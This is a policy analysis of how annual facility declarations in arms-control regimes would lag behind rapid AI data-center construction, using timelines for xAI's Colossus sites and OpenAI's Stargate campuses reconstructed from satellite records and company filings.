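# Fast AI data-center construction as a test of annual declarations

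## Annual declarations and why building speed matters

Arms-control agreements commonly require their members to file formal declarations, usually once a year, of the facilities and equipment that a state or company holds. Inspectors plan their visits from these declarations and compare them with what they find. Several proposals for international limits on AI extend this practice to data centers, the buildings full of specialized chips where companies train and run AI models.

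An AI data center can be built much faster than most of the plants that arms-control inspectors are used to. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started up its Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, in September 2024, only months after work on the site began. Suppose a treaty had required the United States to declare every large AI data center operating at the end of 2024. On the timetable that chemical plants follow, the declaration would have been due on 31 March 2025, when Colossus had already been running for six or seven months. On the timetable for nuclear sites, it would have been due on 15 May, after about eight months of operation. Either delay could have happened without anyone missing a deadline or hiding anything.

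### What inspectors do with a declaration

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and opens civilian plants that handle certain dangerous chemicals to inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013) describes declarations as the basis for the whole verification regime. The treaty ranks chemicals by risk in three lists, and "Schedule 2" is the middle one. Under the treaty text, which the OPCW publishes, inspectors at a Schedule 2 plant check that production levels match the declaration and that nobody has diverted the chemicals to a banned use. They also look for any sign of the more dangerous Schedule 1 substances.

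Routine Schedule 2 inspections also depend on the declaration. They take place at declared sites that handle more than a set quantity, so an undeclared plant gets no routine visit. Even after a new plant is declared, the OPCW has up to a year to make the first inspection. If the same rule had applied to Colossus, with a first declaration on 31 March 2025, the first inspection might not have taken place until March 2026, about eighteen months after start-up.

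Nuclear inspectors also use declarations to decide what to investigate. States submit them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its basic inspection agreement and which requires it to report more. According to the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), the agency compares the declared information with other evidence, such as purchase records or environmental samples, and follows up on any inconsistencies. A complete and accurate declaration therefore reduces the number of questions. It also helps the agency plan its work, including the harder task of gaining assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities.

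Writers on AI verification have adopted the same division. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), splits the task into checking that declared (self-reported) uses of computing power follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second check includes making sure that nobody has a hidden data center.

Fast construction blurs this division. A site that starts up in September but doesn't have to be declared until March is lawful even though it is undeclared. If an analyst in another country sees it in a satellite image in November, she can't tell from the latest declaration whether the site is secret or just not due to be declared yet. The IAEA can ask a state to explain such an inconsistency, and an AI inspectorate could presumably do the same, but only after someone notices the building.

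### Reference dates and filing deadlines

The reference date of a declaration is the day it describes, such as 31 December. The deadline comes weeks or months later, which gives ministries time to collect figures from companies. The time from the reference date to the declaration's arrival is the filing delay (L), and the time from one reference date to the next is the reporting interval (T). Two plants that opened on 1 January and 31 December 2024 would both appear in a declaration due on 31 March 2025, the first after fifteen months and the second after three.

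How much an annual declaration can show about a site before it opens depends on the build time (B), measured from the first physical work to first operation, either for the whole site or for a phase that opens separately. Companies and analysts do not all measure from the same event, so a quoted build time means little without its starting point. If B is longer than the interval between reference dates (T), at least one reference date must fall during construction, and a declaration that covered unfinished sites would include the project. If B is three or four months and T is a year, a site can be built and then operate for months between two reference dates.

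Under the IAEA guidelines, a first declaration normally describes the situation "as of" one day, while the annual updates cover a period and count as valid on the last day of that period. If an update leaves out an item from an earlier declaration, the agency assumes that the earlier entry still applies.

Four existing schemes follow the calendar year. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states 90 days after the year ends to declare past activities. Article 3.b of the Additional Protocol sets a deadline of 15 May, according to the IAEA guidelines. NNSA's *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021), a fact sheet from the US nuclear security agency, gives the same date and adds that a state with no changes must file a return saying so. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, exchange "confidence-building" returns on their laboratories and biodefense research.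 These are due by 15 April, according to UNODA's *Confidence Building Measures*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office. The fourth scheme already covers data centers. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), operators in the EU report their energy figures for the previous calendar year by 15 May.

| Scheme | Who files, and on what | Deadline | Days after 31 December | Legal force |
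|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | States, on past activities with listed chemicals | 90 days after year end (31 March) | 90 | Binding |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | States, on changes in nuclear sites and activities | 15 May | 135 | Binding on states with a protocol in force |
| Biological Weapons Convention returns | States, on laboratories and biodefense research | 15 April | 105 | Political commitment only |
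| EU data-center reports | Operators of centers of 500 kilowatts or more, on energy and equipment | 15 May | 135 | Binding on operators |

The day counts are for a 365-day year and assume that everyone files on time, but in practice some states file late. For 2017, 90 states declared facilities or activities under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and 75 of them (83%) filed at least part of their declaration by the deadline (OPCW, 2019). For 2022, 75 states filed by 31 March 2023, including seven that had nothing to declare, and another 17 declared facilities or activities later (OPCW, 2024).

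The record on biological returns is weaker. The article *BWC Confidence Building Measures* notes that fewer than half of the member states filed in any year before 2021, and that members still disagree about whether they have to. *How to submit*, the instructions from the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the convention's small secretariat, says that states may file late at any time because a late return is much better than none. An AI agreement among the few states that host very large clusters might do better than treaties with well over a hundred members. Still, it would be unwise to assume that declarations will arrive within the legal filing delay.

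The EU scheme, which was designed for another purpose, shows how a yearly return can understate the power demand of a fast-growing site. Operators report the power demand of their installed computing equipment, but if that figure changed during the year they report a weighted average. An operator that ran 50 megawatts of equipment until the end of September and 100 megawatts for the rest of the year would report about 62.5 megawatts, assuming it weighted by time. That figure would reach the database the following May, although the site had been running 100 megawatts since October. Operators also report the month and year a center started operating, so the authorities can date a start-up after the fact. Only the Commission and the member state concerned see the figures for an individual center, and the public sees totals.

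The European Commission's draft amendment, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (March 2026), would let centers still under construction report as well. It would also exempt any data center that exclusively serves a member state's defense and civil protection. That exemption is harmless for an energy-efficiency label, but in an arms-control agreement it would remove some of the sites that other states most wanted to know about.

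As of December 2026, no international agreement in force appears to require states to declare their AI data centers to one another or to an inspectorate. The EU regulation comes closest, but it binds companies, applies only within the EU and concerns energy. So far, only proposals address what an AI declaration would contain and how often states would renew it.

### Why agreements would count computing power

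The most detailed proposal is a full draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on the amount of computation used to train AI models. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Training computation can be defined and measured in advance, and increasing it has been the main source of progress in recent years. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and put those above 10^22 under supervision. The ban would start below the 3 × 10^24 operations that the paper gives for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near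 the state of the art in 2025.

There are also practical reasons to track hardware. A limit on total operations is only as reliable as the parties' knowledge of who has the machines to perform them. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and a handful of companies make nearly all of them. That makes chips easier to track than model files and research ideas, which are easy to copy and hard to count.

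Computing power is still an imperfect proxy for danger. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed limit allows more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research and let a technical body lower the limits. It is also hard to decide which sites a declaration should list. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers work as one. They therefore trust tracking chips more than searching for secret buildings, though they would do both. A declaration that listed only sites above some large size would miss a cluster that a state deliberately spread across several smaller sites.

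Chips differ in speed, so a list needs a common unit. The usual choice is the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Scher and colleagues set it at 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of individual data centers, uses the H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, which is twice as high. The two definitions give the same count for any chip that, like the H100, is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but different counts for other chips.

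Outsiders often know more about a site's electricity supply than about its chips, so the second unit is IT power, which is the electrical power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. The EU regulation distinguishes "rated" load, which is what the building's power and cooling systems can support, from "installed" demand, which is the nominal draw of the machines in the room. A finished but half-empty hall has a high rated load and a low installed demand.

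A site with 100 megawatts of IT power can run at most about 143,000 H100s at full draw (100,000,000 ÷ 700), since one H100 draws 700 watts, according to Scher and colleagues. The true number is lower because the 700 watts covers only the chip, and the same supply must also power the ordinary processors, memory and network switches around it. The Commission's 2026 draft puts the ratio of total power to IT power in Europe at about 1.6 on average and 1.2 with the best technology available, so this site would draw about 160 or 120 megawatts from the grid. Newer chips that do more work per watt would raise the number of H100-equivalents without changing the power figure.

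The EU's reporting threshold of 500 kilowatts corresponds to at most about 700 H100s. Scher and colleagues would require states to declare any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, or about 11 kilowatts of chip power. A cluster of 100,000 chips is far above both thresholds, but it could stay off a list for a time if it were built between annual declarations.

### How often the proposals would renew the list

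Under Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state must submit a register of its clusters within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days after that. The register gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The article sets no reference date, so it is unclear whether a register must be accurate on the day it arrives or may describe the situation some weeks earlier. If states took the second reading, the filing delay would add to the 90 days. The draft also requires notice before any chips are moved, which could reveal a new site before the next register did.

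The document calls its numbers best guesses, and they are not entirely consistent. Article V gives states 120 days to register clusters of every size. An appendix on finding existing chips instead expects states to register clusters of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents on the first day and clusters of 16 only in the second year.

The same document does include a yearly interval in its sketch of how the United States and China might work up to such a treaty. At the second of six stages, the two governments exchange confidential disclosures once a year about their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware that runs them and the locations and capacities of their data centers. Scher and colleagues present this path as hypothetical, not as a recommendation, but it is a plausible first step because it requires much less of both sides than the full treaty. It would also leave the two countries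 relying on annual lists before the inspections and chip-transfer controls were in place to catch omissions.

For methods of monitoring chips, the draft cites three earlier studies: Harack, Trager and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin School, and the reports by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart. Scher and Thiergart outline a method that relies little on periodic lists. States first locate the chips, through self-reports backed by physical inspection or by watching the factories, and then monitor them continuously with cameras or on-chip security features. Their executive summary sets no interval for renewing the self-reports. The method hardly needs one for chips that inspectors have already found, since the cameras would show them leaving. For new chips, it depends on a supply chain secure enough that none reach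 an unwatched building.

The summary of the report by Baker and colleagues does not give an interval either. Three of their six layers are technical: security features built into chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. These could provide a running record, but only at data centers the inspectors know about. To find others, Baker and colleagues rely mainly on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies, and a treaty could not set a timetable for any of these.

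Even 90 days is far longer than a large cluster needs to break the rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass the 10^24 limit in about 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. An annual or quarterly register could not catch such a run while it was under way. The register's purpose is to get inspectors and sensors into a building before the machines start, so it has to reach inspectors in less time than the building takes to construct.

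## How xAI built clusters of 100,000 chips within months

xAI built its first large cluster in Memphis, Colossus 1, in a little over four months. By its own count it built the first part of a larger one, Colossus 2, in three. The satellite record roughly supports the first figure but not the second. Images show land clearing at Colossus 2 more than seven months before the cluster started up, so the company appears to count from a much later event.

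SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. The business then went by the name SpaceXAI and later SpaceXSI, so documents from different months use different names for the same builder.

### An empty factory and rented power

The appliance maker Electrolux closed its South Memphis factory in 2020, leaving an empty building of about 785,000 square feet. According to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, Musk has said that xAI heard estimates of up to two years for a new data center and looked for a vacant factory instead. *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI ‘Colossus’* (Buntz, 2025) puts the estimates at 18 to 24 months.

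SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, gives a similar industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt "greenfield" data center, meaning one on undeveloped land. Colossus 1 reused an existing factory building, so some of the apparent time saving comes from comparing a conversion with new construction. xAI has described Colossus as built "from the ground up", but that is true only of the machines inside the factory.

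Electricity was a harder problem than floor space. The factory came with about 15 megawatts of industrial power, according to Buntz, and the first 100,000 chips needed roughly nine times as much. A utility normally has to build a substation to deliver that much power. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, an article in an independent newsletter, reports that the Memphis utility usually takes 12 to 18 months to do this, and that xAI built its own substation in 97 days and did so twice, at $24 million each.

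xAI started the cluster before the grid connection was ready, so it leased generators and ran the site on portable gas turbines. In January 2025, four months after start-up, Fortune (2025) reported that the utility was still working to supply the first 150 megawatts. A request for another 150 megawatts was under review, and the utility's chief executive could not say when or whether that power would come.

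xAI also installed Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries, for a different purpose. The chips in a training run tend to work and pause together, so the site's demand for power swings sharply. Batteries generate nothing, but they absorb those swings. For cooling, xAI leased a quarter of all the mobile cooling capacity in the United States, by its own account.

*Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that xAI got a head start by taking AI chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company. A builder without a sister company that had also ordered from Nvidia would have had to wait for its own order.

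NVIDIA (2024) says that training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor, but doesn't say how many racks were running by then. xAI divided the building into four halls of about 25,000 chips each, and the first increase in the satellite record is exactly that size, so the 19 days probably refer to only the first hall.

| Step | Usual course | What xAI did at Colossus 1 |
|---|---|---|
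| Building | New construction | Converted an empty factory |
| Grid connection | 12 to 18 months for a substation | Started on portable turbines and paid for its own substations |
| Air permit for generators | Obtained before they run | Treated the turbines as temporary and applied for a permit in early 2025 |
| Cooling | Permanent plant finished before start-up | Leased mobile units and added large cooling towers later |
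| Chips | Order and wait | Took some that Tesla had already received |
| Racks to first training | Not given separately | 19 days |

The estimates of 18 to 24 months cover the whole project, not the individual steps, but the table shows that xAI postponed several slow steps rather than speeding them up. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a dated record of the site, records a second substation as almost connected in March 2025 and a third as fully connected only by February 2026. By then, cooling towers had also replaced the last of the air-cooled chillers. xAI finished the permanent infrastructure about seventeen months after the cluster started up.

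xAI also overlapped work that is usually done in sequence. The first 25,000 chips were running while crews were still filling the other halls. At Colossus 2 (described below), crews installed racks before all of the cooling and power equipment was ready. This is risky because a delay in any one part can leave billions of dollars of chips idle.

After the cluster came online, engineers still had to track down mismatched firmware, cabling faults and random memory errors as it grew, according to Buntz. Such problems reduce how much useful training a new cluster does in its first weeks, but they don't stop it from training.

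### How long Colossus 1 took

The table gives Epoch AI's current estimates for both sites. Epoch bases its dates on satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings, and estimates capacity from the visible cooling equipment. It counts Colossus 1 as started when a new road appeared on the site, and Colossus 2 when land clearing began.

| Site and date | H100-equivalents | IT power (megawatts) | Days since first visible work |
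|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, 24 April 2024 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 11 August 2024 | 25,000 | 35 | 109 |
| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 | 139 | 131 |
| 17 February 2025 | 200,000 | 278 | 299 |
| 22 July 2025 | 276,000 | 340 | 454 |
| 17 September 2025 | 209,000 | 268 | 511 |
| 7 November 2025 | 276,000 | 340 | 562 |
| Colossus 2, 28 February 2025 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 19 October 2025 | 278,000 | 239 | 233 |
| 6 April 2026 | 556,000 | 490 | 402 |
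| 15 June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 | 472 |

Musk announced on 2 September 2024 that the 100,000-chip cluster had come online that weekend, 122 days "from start to finish". Counting back 122 days gives 3 May. The timeline on xAI's web page *Our gigafactory of compute* also starts in May 2024, with a groundbreaking. The road Epoch reported dates from nine days before 3 May. A builder may not count preparing access to a site as groundbreaking, but it is physical work that outsiders can see.

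Other accounts make the project look even shorter. Hetzner writes that xAI selected the site only in June, and the article's headline gives three months from start to finish. The public announcement came on 5 June, 89 days before Musk's post. Since work was visible in April, June can only be when the public learned of the choice. A longer count could start in December 2023, when, according to *The Factory That Changed Everything*, the first traces of the project appeared in public records.

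The date the cluster was completed is uncertain. Epoch's figure of 100,000 chips for 2 September matches Musk's announcement, but Fortune described the facility as not fully online the following January. Fortune may have meant the permanent power supply or the expansion then under way. The September figure is safer to read as the number of chips installed and able to run, not as proof that all 100,000 were running at full power.

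xAI's figures for the doubling to 200,000 chips are harder to reconcile. The company says the doubling took 92 days. If those days had directly followed the first 122, the work would have ended on 3 December 2024, 214 days after groundbreaking. But the timeline on the same web page shows the cluster reaching 200,000 chips in February 2025, 276 days after groundbreaking, which leaves 62 days that neither count includes.

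xAI may have installed the second 100,000 chips by early December and then needed until February to get them all working together. Alternatively, the 92 days may have begun only in early November, when a particular stage of the work started. Nvidia's announcement is some evidence against the second explanation, because it described the doubling as already in progress on 28 October, so a count that began in November would have left out some of the work.

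Epoch dates the doubling to 17 February 2025, 168 days after the first 100,000 chips came online. The date is approximate because it is based on remarks by Musk and a company report of jobs running on more than 150,000 chips. Even so, 168 days is the better figure for how long the site took to double.

In July 2025 xAI added 30,000 chips of a newer Nvidia generation, each worth about 2.5 H100s, which brought Epoch's estimate of the total to 276,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate falls to 209,000 for September and October 2025, when crews had removed some chillers and had not yet connected the third substation. It returns to 276,000 for November, when Epoch expected that substation to be supplying power. The estimate fell because the site could cool and power fewer chips, and nothing indicates that xAI removed any.

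When the AI company Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of Colossus 1, it put the capacity at over 220,000 chips and more than 300 megawatts. This is consistent with Epoch's earlier estimate of about 230,000 chips and 340 megawatts. The agreement also makes it less likely that the figures included equipment that could not all run.

### How long Colossus 2 took

xAI again looked for an existing building for its second site. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, dates the project's start to 7 March 2025, when xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse and two adjacent sites. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates land clearing beside the warehouse to a week earlier, 28 February.

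The outside equipment went in over the summer. Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 chillers by 22 August, enough to cool about 200 megawatts. On 8 September Epoch saw 121 chillers, but the gas turbines that were to supply the site were not yet fully connected. By 19 October the turbines appeared fully connected, and Epoch dates the first cluster to that day.

SpaceX's filing confirms the two short build times reported in the press. According to the filing, the first cluster, with about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, took 91 days to build, and the second, with 110,000 of the newer GB300s, took 64 days. SpaceX does not state what event started either count where it gives these figures.

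xAI may have started counting when the first racks arrived. Ninety-one days before 19 October is 20 July, and Ontiveros and colleagues cite a post by Musk that showed racks already installed in July. xAI is very unlikely to have counted from the purchase of the warehouse, because the cluster would then have come online on 6 June, three months before Epoch saw turbines that were still not fully connected.

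If the count did begin with the racks, it measures something different from the 122 days at Colossus 1, which began with groundbreaking. SpaceX nevertheless compares the two and calls the second "even faster". Measured from first visible work, the second site took longer to start up, at 233 days compared with 131 for the first. But it had nearly three times the computing power, and xAI added more capacity per day of construction (about 1,200 H100-equivalents, compared with 760).

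The 64-day count for the second cluster has the same problem. SpaceX says this cluster followed the first, which Epoch dates to 19 October. If the count started then, it would have ended on 22 December 2025. But Epoch still put the site at 278,000 H100-equivalents on 13 January 2026, and it dates the second cluster to 6 April, 169 days after the first. Counting back 64 days from 6 April gives 1 February, but by mid-January crews had already added a large array of cooling fans that Epoch links to the expansion. Either the cluster came online earlier than Epoch estimates, or the company left some of the construction out of its count.

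Work on this phase's cooling array began between 19 October, when the array was absent, and 13 January, when it was nearly complete. If Epoch's start-up date is right, the build time (B), from first physical work to operation, was between 83 and 169 days.

The third step was the largest. Epoch estimates that the site doubled from 556,000 to 1.11 million H100-equivalents in the 70 days between 6 April and 15 June 2026. In April, work on the cooling array for the second building was only beginning. SpaceX's filing of 1 June describes an expansion of at least 220,000 processors as still to come. Epoch concludes that xAI had completed the expansion by 15 June because the site then had enough cooling for about 850 megawatts and enough generators for about 900.

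That is good evidence that the site could run the chips, but weaker evidence that they were all installed and working. Epoch projects a total of 1.82 million H100-equivalents by February 2027 for a third building, whose roof was half finished in June.

Dates taken from satellite images are imprecise. An image shows only that something had changed by the day it was taken, so work may have begun earlier. Epoch AI also describes its capacity milestones as the earliest points at which it expects a site to have reached a given size, so the actual date may be later. Both errors tend to make the table understate the true build time. The first hall of Colossus 1 may be an exception, because some accounts date its first operation to July 2024, a few weeks before Epoch's first entry.

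How much warning a construction project gives depends on the stage at which an observer detects it. Land clearing began 233 days before Colossus 2 started up, and the racks arrived perhaps 91 days before. The longer figure is the one to compare with an annual declaration, because it covers the whole period in which there was something on the site to declare.

### Gas turbines without permits

xAI could not have kept to these schedules if it had waited for air-pollution permits. In Memphis, the county health department regulated gas generators only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days. xAI was running temporary turbines at Colossus 1 by 2024 and applied for a permit for 15 permanent ones in early 2025. Four months later, according to Scientific American, the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, flew over the site twice and found 35 turbines. The group threatened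 to sue, and the county then approved the 15.

To power Colossus 2, which is in a Memphis warehouse, xAI acquired a former power station a short distance away in Southaven, Mississippi, in mid-2025. Mississippi regulators let the company run portable turbines there for up to twelve months without an air permit. An xAI manager described the plan as "copy and paste" from Colossus 1, according to a US senator's letter that Scientific American cites.

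xAI added turbines as the cluster grew. The company said in January 2026 that it was running 27. State regulators counted 46 in May, 60 in June and 69 in July, when the plant's capacity had reached about 1,775 megawatts. Scientific American notes that the July count is more than double the number xAI had acknowledged. Both figures can be correct, because xAI had added 42 turbines during 2026, according to state records.

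The legal dispute is over whether the turbines count as temporary. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil-rights organization, sued, arguing that dozens of portable turbines working together form a single stationary power plant, which needs a permit under the federal Clean Air Act. It estimated that 33 of them could emit about 2,500 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. The federal Environmental Protection Agency had said in January that large temporary turbines might still need permits. Mississippi maintained that each turbine was exempt if it was removed within a year.

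In June the US Department of Justice moved to join the case on xAI's side and asked the court to dismiss it. The department argued that cutting power to Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security. On 30 July, just before the first turbines reached their twelve-month limit, a state commission agreed to let 13 of them run until the end of the year. The rest are to leave in stages as xAI completes a permanent plant of 41 turbines, which does have a permit. Some of the temporary units may stay until July 2027. The lawsuit and a separate challenge to the permanent plant's permit were still unresolved in August 2026.

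These disputes moved more slowly than the construction. The NAACP filed its suit about six months after the first cluster at Colossus 2 started up, and by the time the state signed its agreement, the site had grown to four times the size of that first cluster. xAI built each site in less than twelve months, so it could build a cluster and run it for months before a twelve-month exemption expired. Neighbors of the Southaven plant bore much of the harm, from noise and possibly from air pollution.

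### Whether other builders could do the same

xAI has now done it more than once, so Colossus 1 was not a fluke. It has also bought an 810,000-square-foot warehouse in Southaven for a third data center, and in July 2026 Musk announced a fourth, in Memphis. Large empty buildings are evidently not hard to find, at least in that region.

Gardizy reports in *How Elon Musk's Supercomputer Freaked Out AI Rivals* that the speed of the first build stunned competitors and fueled a race for larger data centers. Competitors had not matched that speed by September 2025, when Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that xAI had built in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. That comparison somewhat overstates xAI's speed advantage, because after six months Colossus 2 had its cooling in place but not yet a working cluster.

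Every developer has a financial reason to build this quickly. Cleanview, an energy-data firm, estimates that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a 210-megawatt cluster would earn roughly $175 million to $210 million a month. A $24 million private substation and the extra fuel that portable turbines burn cost little by comparison. The chips are the main expense. Epoch estimates capital costs of $5.3 billion for the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 and $9.1 billion for the first cluster at Colossus 2.

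The supply of rental equipment is a tighter limit than money. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which rents out gas turbines, owned about 600 megawatts of capacity in September 2025, and two thirds of it was already serving xAI. If Colossus 1 really took a quarter of the country's mobile cooling, no more than three other projects of that size could have used the same method at the same time. Manufacturers can expand the supply, but that takes time, and xAI has already reserved much of what Solaris has on order.

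A government that wanted a cluster quickly would face different limits. It could exempt the site from permits, requisition generators and hand over a suitable building, which would remove most of the legal risk that xAI accepted. But it could not supply the site with 100,000 advanced chips in a few months unless it had already bought or stockpiled them. xAI could go from first rack to first training in 19 days only because the chips had already been made and delivered.

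## How large campuses open one building at a time

xAI saved time by moving into empty buildings. Most developers of very large AI campuses start on open land, where they have to level the ground, lay roads and bring in electricity before a single chip can run. Such a campus takes longer to open than a converted factory. It can then add hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents within a few months, because the next few buildings are already well advanced when the first one starts up.

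The developer repeats one building design and staggers the work. One crew can pour the foundations of the third building while another puts the roof on the first. The buildings share roads and, up to a point, a substation, so much of the delay in preparing the site comes before the first building opens.

### Stargate Abilene

Abilene, Texas, has the first campus of Stargate, a $500 billion program in which OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank are building data centers for OpenAI's use. The developer Crusoe is putting up eight buildings there, and Oracle owns the chips. The dates in the table come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a record like those for the Colossus sites.

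| Date | Buildings running | H100-equivalents | IT power (megawatts) | Days since land clearing | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Start of land clearing |
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 127,000 | 103 | 483 | Satellite image and Crusoe's announcement |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 255,000 | 206 | 572 | Completion date in a state filing, consistent with images |
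| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 509,000 | 412 | 722 | Estimate from images and an Oracle post |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 764,000 | 618 | 832 | Oracle's statement to investors |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 1,019,000 | 824 | 884 | Forecast, not confirmed |

The first building, with an eighth of the site's capacity, took 483 days, nearly four times as long as the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1. If the last row is right, the other seven buildings followed within 401 days.

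On 26 September 2025, when building 1 was complete, trucks and construction equipment still stood around building 2. Crews had installed some of the chillers for building 3 and finished the roof of building 4. The later buildings do not seem to have gone up faster than the first. Epoch AI's date for buildings 3 and 4 assumes that they also took about sixteen months from land clearing, which would mean work on them began around January 2025. Crusoe opened the buildings in quick succession because it had several under construction at once.

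Repeating a design doesn't seem to shorten the first phase at a new site either. Crusoe is using the same style of building at Goodnight, a Texas campus that may be for Google. According to a copy of Epoch AI's database that Globaia (2026) published in September, land clearing there began on 19 May 2025 and the first building is forecast to open on 15 December 2026. That would take 575 days, three months longer than at Abilene.

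Abilene also had a head start on power, with a 200-megawatt substation that dates from 2022, two years before land clearing. Epoch AI judged it large enough for the first two buildings. But *OpenAI Stargate*, Epoch AI's April 2026 survey of the program's US sites, estimates that those buildings draw about 300 megawatts including cooling, so they probably also needed some of the site's gas turbines. A second substation, of 1 gigawatt, was unfinished when building 1 opened and looked nearly complete in January 2026, four months before buildings 3 and 4 started up.

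Leaving building 1 idle until all eight were finished would have cost Oracle between $1.1 billion and $1.4 billion, at Cleanview's rate of earnings per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates that the building itself cost $3.9 billion, including its chips.

The dates after December 2025 are less firm than they look in the table. Buildings 3 and 4 appeared complete on 24 March 2026, and Epoch AI at first counted them as running. On 22 April Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational at Abilene, which is the capacity of two buildings. Epoch AI then halved its estimate of operational capacity and moved the start date for buildings 3 and 4 to late May.

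Buildings 5 and 6 started up earlier than expected. An Epoch AI dataset from mid-2026 listed 1 November as the start date for all of the last four buildings. On a call with investors on 10 September, Clay Magouyrk of Oracle said the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 megawatts, to its customer. Epoch AI takes "delivered" to mean that the chips were installed and ready to use. Crews were still fitting out buildings 5 and 6 in late July, so both buildings must have started up in the six weeks before the call.

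Buildings 7 and 8 are probably running by now, but the evidence is thin. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a list generated automatically from its database, records their 255,000 H100-equivalents as progress made on 1 November, but that date is an old forecast that has now passed. In March, building 8 looked roughly the way building 3 had looked the previous September, and Epoch AI expected at the time that building 3 would need seven months from that point. It has since moved building 3's start to late May, nearly eight months after that point. The same reasoning would now put building 8's start in mid-November.

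### The other Stargate sites

OpenAI's partners began work on the six US sites other than Abilene within about five months of one another. Together with Abilene, they would draw more than 9 gigawatts including cooling, about as much as New York City at peak demand, according to Epoch AI's survey. None of the six was running when last observed.

| Site | First visible work | Latest dated observation | Planned IT power (megawatts) | Forecast |
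|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | 1 August 2025 | 14 April 2026: steel frames going up for three buildings, first roof under way | 1,400 | First building August 2027, tenth November 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 27 September 2025 | 23 March 2026: framing and roofing of first building under way | 857 | Whole site by end of 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 1 October 2025 | 19 October 2026: work on the power plant not yet begun | 1,750 | Whole site by end of 2028 |
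| Lordstown, Ohio | 12 October 2025 | 30 July 2026: roof mostly in place | 214 | March 2027 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 4 December 2025 | 12 March 2026: groundwork for first building | 988 | Whole site by end of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 2 January 2026 | 24 July 2026: first two buildings about half roofed | 902 | Whole site by end of 2028 |

Four sites share the same forecast, a cautious date for the whole campus that gives little idea of when the first building will open. For Milam County, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* starts from a median of 2 to 2.5 years between land clearing and reaching 1 gigawatt, which points to about the beginning of 2028. It then adds a year because delays are more likely than early finishes. The date for Port Washington comes from an environmental analysis, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*. First buildings could open much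 sooner. In April, Epoch AI noted regulatory filings under which the developer would deliver Milam's first building by October 2026.

Only the Shackelford forecast covers each building separately. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, the first building should start up about two years after land clearing, and the other nine should follow over the next fifteen months, on average one every 50 days. Each would hold at least 300,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as a building at Abilene.

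The Shackelford dates have already slipped. An earlier Epoch AI dataset had the first computing power there running on 1 January 2027, seven months before the current forecast. Vantage, the developer, has promised to hand the first building to the tenant in late 2026. Epoch AI instead starts from the completion date in a state filing, February 2027, and allows six more months to install and test the equipment.

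The date of a groundbreaking ceremony can be a poor guide to when work began. In Michigan, OpenAI and its partners broke ground on 1 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan* (2026). Land clearing had started 179 days earlier, by the dates in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan*. In contrast, OpenAI announced in September 2025 that SoftBank had already broken ground at Lordstown, some weeks before the first land clearing recorded in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Lordstown*.

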